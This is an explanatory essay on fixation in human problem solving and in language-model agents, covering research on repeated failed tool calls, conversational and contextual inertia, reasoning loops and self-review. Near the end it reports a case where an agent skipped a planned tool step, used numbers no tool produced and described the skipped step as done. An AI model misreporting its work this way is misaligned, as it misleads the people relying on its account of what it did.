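The forgetting explanation relates most directly to fixation. To test it, researchers need to know what the wrong idea is, so Smith and Blankenship (*Incubation effects*, 1989) planted one. They used rebuses, puzzles in which the arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase. For example, "you just me" means "just between you and me". Some came with a misleading clue, such as "beside".

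Across four experiments, people solved more of the puzzles they had previously failed if they returned to them after a delay. The groups that benefited most from the delay had also forgotten more of the clues, as the theory predicts. Gilhooly describes a similar result with word problems. Longer breaks led to more forgetting, and people who had forgotten a misleading clue were more likely to find the answer. The link between forgetting and solving is a correlation, though. A longer break may weaken the memory of a clue and help with the puzzle for separate reasons.

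If forgetting helps people break fixation, remembering more should make it harder. Smith, Bushouse and Lord (2009) tested this in *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* by comparing 24 individuals with 34 groups of three, because groups remember more than individuals. Everyone saw a clue for three seconds and then a rebus for 30 seconds. After 15 minutes of mathematical puzzles, they saw the rebuses again without the clues.

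| Out of 8 hard puzzles | Solved before the break | Solved after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, misleading clues | 1.21 | 2.37 |
| Individuals, helpful clues | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Groups, misleading clues | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| Groups, helpful clues | 3.62 | 4.24 |

The individuals' results fit the theory, because individuals improved significantly only on the puzzles with misleading clues. The groups' results fit less well. Groups remembered about six of the eight misleading clues, compared with three and a half for individuals, yet they improved at least as much. Remembering a bad idea evidently doesn't always keep people stuck on it. One member of a group may still think of the answer and convince the others.

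The experiment also had no group that worked without a break. The misleading clues were gone the second time, and people had another 30 seconds for each puzzle, so some of the improvement might have happened without the break.

A forgotten idea may still be in memory and only be harder to recall in a new situation. Smith and Beda (2019) tested this in *Old Problems in New Contexts* by linking wrong ideas to photographs of places. Students memorised three misleading words with each photograph, such as "fortune", "fat" and "chart" with an airport or a restaurant. They then saw "luck", "belly" and "pie" on the same photograph and had five seconds to find a word that goes with all three, which was "pot". They solved 42% to 44% of such problems, compared with about 60% for people in earlier research who had not learned misleading words.

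The students then had another five seconds on each problem, either almost immediately or two to three minutes later, with the same photograph or a new one. In both experiments, with 146 and 120 students, they solved more of the problems they had initially failed if the second attempt came after the delay. A new photograph also helped, but only after the delay. This benefit was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and was statistically significant only when Smith and Beda combined the two experiments.

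The photographs contained no hints, and students had equally long delays with old and new ones, so neither useful cues nor extra unconscious work can explain why the new photograph helped. The simplest explanation is that the old one kept reminding students of the wrong words. For the programmer, this would mean that a walk helps less if she comes back to a screen full of cache code.

### Changing the problem

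Henok, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2018), in *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving*, varied the form of a problem. They gave 63 students the cheap necklace problem, either on paper or with real metal chains that could be opened and closed. In the first session, 43% solved it with chains, compared with 6% on paper. Two weeks later, everyone tried again with the same materials. Among those who had failed the first time, 44% of the chain group and 15% of the paper group now solved it.

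In a second experiment, Henok and colleagues swapped the materials after two weeks. Of the 23 people who had failed on paper, 14 (61%) solved the problem with the chains. Of the 20 who had failed with the chains, only one (5%) solved it on paper. The researchers conclude that the materials people have when they come back matter more than the understanding they built before the break.

The experiments can't show how much the break itself helped, because nobody switched materials without one. But a comparison across the two experiments suggests that the gain among people who switched from paper to chains probably came mostly from having the chains. Of the 62 people who started with chains, 26 (42%) solved the problem in their first session, with no break and no earlier attempt. Of the 23 who switched from paper, 61% solved it, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

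Real objects don't always help, as Luchins found with real jars. Perhaps a chain helps because someone playing with it can open a middle link without planning to and discover that they can take the chain apart. Pouring water doesn't reveal the shorter formula in the same way. Other research on the necklace fits this idea. Chu and colleagues found that the most effective help combined hints against the obvious first move with a chain whose three links had different colours, which made them easier to see as separate pieces.

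Switching between tasks is a milder change. Kaplan gave people ten minutes each on five problems, one of which was to list the consequences of an imaginary event. Some finished each problem before starting the next, while others split their time on each problem into two parts. The second group listed 20.4 consequences on average, against 15.7 for the first. Lu, Akinola and Mason (2017), in *"Switching On" Creativity*, found that people who constantly alternated between two creative tasks did better than those who switched once halfway through and those who switched whenever they liked. Most people given a choice of schedules didn't choose constant alternation, even when they could earn money for doing well. People may be poor judges of when they need to stop, which fits with the chess players who felt open-minded while looking at the same squares.

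### Requiring alternatives

Asking someone to look for a better idea is often not enough, as with the chess players and the participants Luchins warned. Requiring people to produce or consider specific alternatives before they continue works better.

*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (Dow, Glassco et al., 2010) compared two schedules for giving criticism to 33 inexperienced designers, who made web advertisements for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, and received the same amount of criticism. The serial group received it after each prototype, while the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving any, then two more before receiving the rest. The parallel group's advertisements attracted more clicks online and higher ratings from experts, and its prototypes were more varied.

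Both groups went through several rounds of revision, so the advantage came from the order of the work. Designers who received criticism of one prototype could repair it, while those with three could compare them and drop one. The experiment doesn't show whether the comparison or the later feedback mattered more. None of the designers started with a plainly wrong approach, so the results are more about finding better designs than escaping from a mistake.

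"Consider the opposite" is a procedure for judging evidence in which people ask, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find more faults in the study they disagree with and come away with stronger views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this, but telling them to follow the procedure worked much better.

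Telling people to consider the opposite addresses the part of fixation in which they explain away evidence, but it works best when the opposite is obvious. The opposite of "the death penalty deters murder" is easy to state, but the opposite of "the cache is at fault" is only "the cache is not at fault". Considering that might get the programmer to take the failed tests seriously, but it won't make her think of time zones.

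Seeing an example of another solution can help people break fixation, but they may then fixate on the example. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, showed engineers a sample design before they began their own. The engineers copied features from it, including some that the instructions prohibited.

Other people's ideas can have a similar effect. Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2019) asked 80 pairs of students to list ways of improving their university (*Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*). Pairs who could see each other's ideas covered 12.6 categories on average, and pairs who couldn't covered 14.1. Expecting to be judged had a larger effect, reducing the average from 15.1 to 11.7. In later experiments, breaks reduced the harm from seeing a partner's ideas. So it is probably better for people to write down their own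 alternatives before they see anyone else's or have theirs evaluated.

Kaplan's water-jar experiment also tested whether considering alternatives helps. One group worked without a break, but spent two minutes on each problem brainstorming ways to solve it and then chose the best of 15 methods the experimenter showed them. They were less likely to stick to the old formula than people who just worked on the problems. It isn't clear whether brainstorming or seeing the experimenter's methods helped.

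### What each remedy changes

A break mainly changes what comes to mind. If the programmer has been thinking about caches all afternoon, she may think of them less readily the next morning, especially if she doesn't start by rereading her notes. A break won't change how the bug report describes the problem, and if she is defending what she told her manager, she may be just as committed to it after a night's sleep.

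Putting the problem in a new form changes how she represents it. She could plot the wrong appointments on a timeline that shows local and universal time side by side. She could then see the one-day shift even if she still believed the cache was the cause, much as people with metal chains could find the solution without first giving up their plan.

Requiring three possible causes adds alternatives but doesn't remove the old idea or the evidence collected for it. It works only if the causes are really different. If she listed "the page cache", "the browser cache" and "the server cache", she would follow the rule but still suspect only caching.

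## How an agent's earlier output makes repetition more likely

An agent rereads its earlier arguments before every step, so a break doesn't help it the way a night away from the cache bug may help a programmer. The earlier text also raises the chance of repetition more directly, because a language model works by predicting how a text continues.

### Continuing a pattern

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then a program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model learned to assign these probabilities mostly by predicting existing documents, which are repetitive. A name that has come up once will probably come up again, and a page with three spelling mistakes probably has a fourth. To predict well, a model has to learn such patterns, whether or not anyone wants them continued.

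Researchers have identified part of the mechanism that makes models repeat earlier text. Models use attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a weight and draws most on the tokens with the highest weights. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and some of them, called induction heads, copy earlier tokens. When the latest token has occurred before, an induction head gives a high weight to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if the context contains the command "clear_cache(calendar)" and the agent has just written "clear_cache(", an induction head makes "calendar" more likely. Other heads suppress copying, so the chance of repetition depends on the balance between the two kinds of head.

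Copying is often useful, and probably helps explain why a few worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a new task. But in a long agent run, most of the examples available to copy are the agent's own earlier replies.

### What a recorded failure does to the next action

To find out whether a recorded error message really steers a model away from the failed action, Gumaan measured the probability of that action before and after the record showed it failing. The difference is the corrective gain:

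G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here a is the failed action, o is the error message and C is the context before the attempt. A positive G means the record made the model less likely to repeat the action, as intended, and a negative G means it made repetition more likely. G is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding a contact. Gumaan damaged correct tool calls in fixed ways, for example by dropping a required argument, so that every model faced the same failures. The six models were very small, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

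The gain was negative for all six, at −17.4 nats on average. That means the exact call became over thirty million times more likely, an increase that is possible because any exact string of text starts out extremely unlikely. Spread over the whole call, the increase made each token about 2.8 times as likely. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four candidates, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. A model that always wrote its most likely token would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, and in none before.

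Recording a failed call adds both the wording of the call and an error message to the context. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." For the smallest model, adding the call with this neutral reply produced a rise of 21.7 nats, which measures the effect of the wording. Replacing the neutral reply with the real error message added 2.2 nats, which measures the effect of the message, for a total rise of 23.9 nats.

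| Model | Parameters | Rise from wording (nats) | Rise from error message (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
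| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The wording accounts for 83% of the average rise in the probability of repetition. The error message, which should have lowered that probability, raised it slightly further, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second experiment, three of the models repaired short Python programs. The interpreter's error messages made repetition slightly less likely there, but the wording still had a far larger effect.

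More tests on two of the models fit this explanation. Neither shortening the error message nor expanding it to name the correct argument made a clear difference. Recording the same failure twice instead of once added another 3.3 nats.

Copying from the context also made the correct call more likely, by 4.3 nats, since it usually shares most of its tokens with the failed call. But the failed call gained much more. Its gain was 13.7 nats smaller when the record showed a different wrong call failing, so most of the effect comes from the particular call in the record.

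Within each family that had more than one size, the effect was weaker in the larger models, mainly because they copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against using it as a prediction. The models behind most serious coding agents are far more capable than the ones tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether they behave the same way or how strong the effect would be. Running the same test on them would take few resources.

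### Mistakes in the record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a related problem in much larger models. The researchers gave models a list pairing each word with a number. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked its accuracy on turn 100.

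A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the last recorded total was 40 and the new word was worth 7, then 47 was correct. An earlier error therefore didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct but did worse when it contained errors, so the length of the context doesn't explain the drop. Sinha and colleagues think the models were continuing the more general pattern of a record in which answers are often wrong, since they weren't repeating one particular wrong sum.

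All these models answered immediately. The researchers also tested Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and planted errors had no effect on them, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success rather than for a likely continuation. They may also have worked on each turn afresh because the context no longer held their reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning never referred to the earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for a sum, which a model can redo from the beginning, but an agent halfway through a repair usually has to build on its earlier work.

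Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled this effect, because the agent repeated earlier mistakes or built on them. These are rough estimates, and no one can tell from a log whether the earlier mistake caused the later one or both came from the same misunderstanding.

### Imitating earlier replies

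In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for imitation in a model's attention weights. When a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gives unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies, which appears as diagonal lines on a plot of the weights. The researchers believe this pattern comes from a tendency to imitate earlier replies, which they call "conversational inertia". As a run gets longer, the share of attention going to the model's own replies grows, while the share going to the environment's responses stays about the same.

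The diagonals suggest that the model is copying its earlier decisions, but they don't prove it. Agents often write in a fixed format, so the tenth token may serve the same purpose in every reply. Attending to the same position in earlier replies may just help the model keep to the format.

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of an agent's history more directly. At selected points in a run, they had the model choose an action twice for the same state of the environment, once after reading a long history and once after reading only the recent part of it. Any difference between the two choices must come from the history or from chance, because the environment was the same.

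The amount of history also affected results over whole runs. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. In a maze, it scored 39 with the full history and 74 with six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap, averaging 48.3 with the full history and 58.6 with six rounds. GPT-4o-mini's averages differed little, at 64.6 and 66.0, and it did clearly better with the full history on two of the eight tasks. Old rounds contain useful information as well as patterns to imitate, and which matters more seems to depend on the model and the task.

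Wan and colleagues then used the pairs of actions to train the model to prefer the action it had chosen with the shorter history, without telling it which action had worked better. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the diagonal attention by about 11%. The average score rose from 64.9 to 67.4 with six rounds of history, and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. The trained model with its full history still did worse than the untrained model with only six rounds.

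Training barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's average, which went from 58.6 to 58.7 with six rounds and fell slightly with the full history. The largest gain in the paper, 7.6 points for Qwen3-8B, came from combining the training with a procedure that periodically clears most of the history. Training added 3.6 points over using that procedure alone.

### Keeping to earlier reasoning

A model can also keep an assumption while wording each reply differently. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, showed how early assumptions cause trouble when information arrives bit by bit. They split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will say three hours, and it has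 to change its answer to five once it learns that melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% when the model received the whole task at once and 65% when it received the task in pieces, one after another. Every model did worse with the pieces, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and splitting the task over just two messages was enough to lower performance. Laban and Hayashi found that the models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. The clinic's agent is in much the same position if it opens the file with the cache before the file with the time-zone setting.

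Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this reliance more closely in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They split up instructions, and they also had the simulated user state a problem with wrong values and then correct them. They asked GPT-4o to rate how closely the model's final answer followed its previous reply in its reasoning steps, not just its wording.

In most conversations the answer followed the previous reply closely, and this was about equally common in conversations that ended with right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues call this contextual inertia and conclude that models keep to their earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad.

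One example is a question about the cost of John's physical therapy. He went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time, at $125 an hour, so the total is $3,000. Before the model was given the price, it assumed that insurance would pay 80% of the cost, though nobody had mentioned insurance. When it got the price, it correctly calculated $3,000, but then applied the insurance it had made up earlier and answered $600.

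Chen and colleagues' finding that models are equally attached to good and bad reasoning could hide some ability to tell the two apart. They sorted conversations by whether the final answer was correct, not by whether the earlier reasoning was sound. A conversation in which the model dropped a bad assumption and recovered would therefore count as a good one.

They also traced the sources of wrong answers on problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the final turn. The share was also above 70% for o3 and GPT-5-mini, two stronger models that reason before answering. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model made these judgements.

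Receiving information in pieces made the models less likely to answer correctly on the first try, though they could still solve the problems. The success rate of a single final answer dropped by over 20% on average, but the chance that at least one of eight answers was right dropped by less than 7%.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and also answers to which the original model would have assigned a high probability if it had received all the information in one message. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems given in pieces from 64% to 86%. Training on the same conversations with a reward for correctness alone raised it to 80%. After the new training, models followed their earlier reasoning less in conversations that had gone badly, but still kept close to it in those that had gone well.

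With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B improved too, from 79% to 92%. Together with the results for o3, this suggests that reasoning before answering doesn't protect a model from its own assumptions as well as it protected the Qwen3 models from wrong totals. This may be because a model can redo a sum without looking at its old answers, but can mistake an assumption for one of the facts of the problem.

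### Why reasoning models loop

Models that write out long reasoning sometimes get stuck repeating themselves within a single answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times.

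Models looped most often at temperature zero, where they always choose the most likely next token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. At zero, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose answers it had learned from, looped in only 4%. Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. A small model that learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause.

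Researchers demonstrated two ways a model can start repeating itself by training small models to find a route through an artificial network. In the first, the model reaches a junction where one of five paths is right. The training examples take the right path 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the five paths apart divides the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Returning to the start keeps its 30%, so it is the most likely single move. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely move, so it keeps going back. An agent could get stuck on a bug in the same way. If it can't tell which of several unfamiliar causes is right, it gives each a small probability, and it may adjust the cache again because that is familiar.

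In the second, the training examples were split evenly among the five paths at each return to the junction. The trained model also chose almost evenly, but it slightly favored some paths, and these were mostly the same from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, it kept taking the same one or two paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. With some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

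Copying from the record doesn't fully explain these preferences. The model's second choice was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though at temperature zero the model never acted on it and so never wrote it down. Some of the repetition that looks like attachment to an earlier choice may therefore come from the model having the same preference each time.

Once a loop has started, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues found that real reasoning models became more likely to continue a loop as they repeated the same text. They reproduced this in the artificial network, in the setting where the model kept returning to the start, by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. The probability of another repetition then approached 100% as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

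Pipis and colleagues later corrected the paper because the models in the artificial experiments had trained on filler tokens instead of ignoring them. When they retrained the affected models, some results changed, including how strongly repetition reinforces a loop in the setting with five equally good paths. The figures here for the artificial network are the corrected ones. The main conclusions stood, and the error didn't affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

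### Repeated words and repeated strategies

Two of the loops that Pipis and colleagues describe look very different. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair letters into two-letter words. It kept deriving the same fact about how a word is formed, and eventually wrote the same sentence over and over. In the other, the model was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, noticed the contradiction and restarted the analysis. Then it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times.

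The first loop ended in verbatim repetition, which Gumaan measured and which copying explains well. In the second, the model stuck to one strategy. It responded to evidence that something was wrong, but made the same error each time it started again. Chen and colleagues measured something closer to this when they compared reasoning steps. The clinic's agent, which tried one cache fix after another, is another example.

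Evidence about repeated wording doesn't necessarily apply to repeated beliefs. When Gumaan blocked a small model from repeating failed calls, the model looped less but solved no more tasks. Induction heads can explain why an agent repeats a command word for word, but it is much less clear that they explain why it keeps believing in a cache problem while writing entirely new code. The agent's earlier arguments, still in the context, may make the belief seem settled. The model might also think of a cache problem first without any record, as with the preferences in the artificial network, and in that case deleting the record won't remove the belief.

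## When self-review strengthens a wrong answer and when it corrects it

Many agent loops have the model check its own work to catch mistaken beliefs. But when the clinic's agent reviews its third cache fix, it may still not think of time zones, and its argument for the cache theory is still in the context. It may also favour the theory simply because it came up with it. This last influence is the easiest for researchers to isolate, by changing what a model sees of its earlier answer.

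### Showing a model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", a comparison that can't be made with people because they remember what they said.

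The second prompt could also include advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see that answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the advice contradicted its answer, the rates were 85% and 39%. With no advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information.

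Copying from the context explains much of the repetition in small models, but it doesn't fully explain this. In another task, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question. However, an error about even numbers is very easy to spot, and a model may rely more on its earlier answer when the question is hard.

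The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the first answer and 31.3% when it couldn't.

We would expect a careful reasoner to do the opposite. Another model's answer is at least some independent evidence, while a model's own earlier answer contains nothing that it couldn't work out again. The researchers suggest that the model treats its own visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that led to it. People similarly grow fonder of an option after choosing it, a tendency called choice-supportive bias.

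GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their first answers more often when they could see those answers. In all these experiments, the first answer was a single letter. An agent's context usually contains pages of argument for its approach, which could strengthen the bias or give the agent more chances to notice a flaw.

### Giving contrary advice too much weight

The same experiment also found a tendency in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%:

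0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, a fall that large would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as the rule allows.

Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate and explained that this was no better than chance, Gemma switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

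When Gemma could see its answer, it still gave contrary advice about twice the proper weight, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer. This overweighting partly offset the boost, leaving the model slightly overconfident on average. A roughly correct average doesn't mean the model weighs evidence well, though. An agent with both biases will tend to keep a wrong answer when nobody objects, and to give up a right one when a reviewer objects for a bad reason.

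Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models too deferential. They argue that this can't be ordinary flattery, because flattery would lead models to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement.

### The Martingale Score

Becoming more confident after further thought isn't a mistake in itself, since the first idea may be right. To find out whether models do it too readily, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a pattern across many questions. Their measure uses a rule of rational belief: on average, someone's present belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will move. A person who is 70% sure of something, and expects to be 80% sure after thinking about it, already has reason to be 80% sure. In symbols:

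E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

Here b is the probability that the reasoner gives to a statement beforehand, and Δb is how much that probability changes. To test the rule, the researchers fit a straight line to the changes:

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and ε is the part of each change that the line doesn't explain. A rational reasoner has a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means the opposite.

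For example, suppose a model starts at 0.7 on half of the questions and at 0.3 on the other half, and that these beliefs move on average to 0.8 and 0.2. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, so the slope is:

(0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, debatable opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. These are the scores for step-by-step reasoning without any special instructions:

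| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these scores except GPT-4o's on forecasts differ from zero by more than chance would explain. They are much smaller than the 0.5 in the example because they cover a single step of reasoning. The effect can build up over several steps. If each step moved a belief 10% further from 0.5, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.66 after five steps.

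The researchers also told the models either to consider that they might be wrong or to argue only for their existing belief. Across all three kinds of question, the average score was 0.072 with the critical instruction, 0.075 with neither instruction and 0.082 with the one-sided instruction, and the margins of error overlap. The critical instruction made little difference, as did telling people to be fair and unbiased in the death penalty experiment.

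Under debate, none of the 18 combinations of model and instruction showed clear entrenchment on forecasts, but 13 had higher entrenchment scores on paper decisions than they did under step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is rough because a turn in a debate isn't the same as a step of reasoning. Still, a second copy of a model evidently doesn't always make up for the first one's bias.

The score is limited as evidence of a fault because it shows that the earlier and later beliefs don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong. A model that started out too cautious and then became more confident for good reasons would also have a positive score. The researchers also didn't measure the models' beliefs directly. They had GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimate the probability, so the score partly reflects how convincing GPT-4o found the text. Other models and two human raters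 mostly agreed with GPT-4o's estimates, although the humans rated only about 20 problems each.

There is some evidence that entrenchment reduces accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On forecasts, set-ups with Martingale Scores near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with Martingale Scores around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. For paper decisions, He and colleagues couldn't show such a link, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves inconsistent. The link for forecasts is a correlation across set-ups, so poor reasoning could cause both the entrenchment and the errors.

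### Reviewing without outside help

Researchers have doubted self-review since the first self-refinement loops. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, and accuracy generally fell. They pointed out that some earlier studies reporting gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The same year, Liang, He and colleagues introduced the term "degeneration of thought" for a model's inability to produce new ideas through reflection once it is confident in an answer, even a wrong one. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that models scored their own work above its actual quality, and that the gap grew as they refined it.

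Later open models still had trouble finding their own mistakes. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B fill in a five-point checklist after every three steps of a task, covering points including their assumptions and whether they were still heading in the right direction. Huang examined 100 completed checklists and found that 90 were formulaic and reported no problem. The checks changed the final answer in only one of 120 runs, and they took up so much space that a quarter of Llama's runs were cut short.

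The checklist didn't improve results on any of the six kinds of task, though with only ten problems of each kind per model, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. In a larger comparison on 300 problems, the two models averaged 15.0% when answering directly, 13.4% after three rounds of Self-Refine, and 19.2% with Reflexion, which uses feedback from the environment between attempts. Reflexion also allowed three attempts at each problem, so its advantage may not come entirely from the feedback.

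The models in these experiments kept their errors more because they didn't look for them than because self-review reinforced them. The effect on an agent may be much the same, since each "no problems found" stays in its context.

### Whole plans and next steps

Self-review can help a great deal when the first attempt is usually wrong. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on two kinds of planning. The model either wrote a complete plan before acting or chose its next step after seeing what had happened so far. Then either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, reviewed the result, and the original model revised it. Some reviewers had a checklist of six types of error, such as misunderstanding the goal or breaking a constraint.

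This table gives the change in the share of correct answers after revision, averaged over the six models:

| Reviewer | Whole plans (percentage points) | Next steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with checklist | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| The model itself, no checklist | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checklist | +30.8 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no checklist | +14.8 | +3.7 |

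Part of the contrast between the two columns comes from how often the models were right to begin with. Before revision, they got 9% to 31% of whole plans right, compared with 60% to 79% of next steps. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The overall change is then:

(1 − p)f − ps

Suppose a review fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. It raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points if 22% of first answers are right, but lowers it by about 12 if 79% are right. A reviewer that can't tell good answers from bad ones could look useful on hard tasks and harmful on easy ones. To break even when 79% of first answers are right, a reviewer would have to fix wrong answers at nearly four times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

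The checklist made self-review much more effective on whole plans. But Sun and colleagues graded the plans using the same six types of error, so the checklist also gave the models outside information about how their plans would be graded.

The paper includes one example in which a review introduces an error into a valid step and another in which a review corrects a faulty plan. The examples come from different tasks, so they illustrate both outcomes but don't explain what determines which one occurs.

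In the first case, an agent was comparing early predictions about AI. It had collected phrases such as "5-15 years" and correctly planned to use a tool to turn them into numbers. When it reviewed its work, it recommended skipping this step to save time. In the revised version, it went straight to the calculation, using numbers that no tool had produced, and described the skipped step as already done.

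In the second, an agent had to compress the files in a folder and send them to someone on WeChat. Its plan was to open folders with a single click, which often only selects them, and to type "Compress" into a search bar that the right-click menu doesn't have. The review found both errors, and the revised plan was correct.

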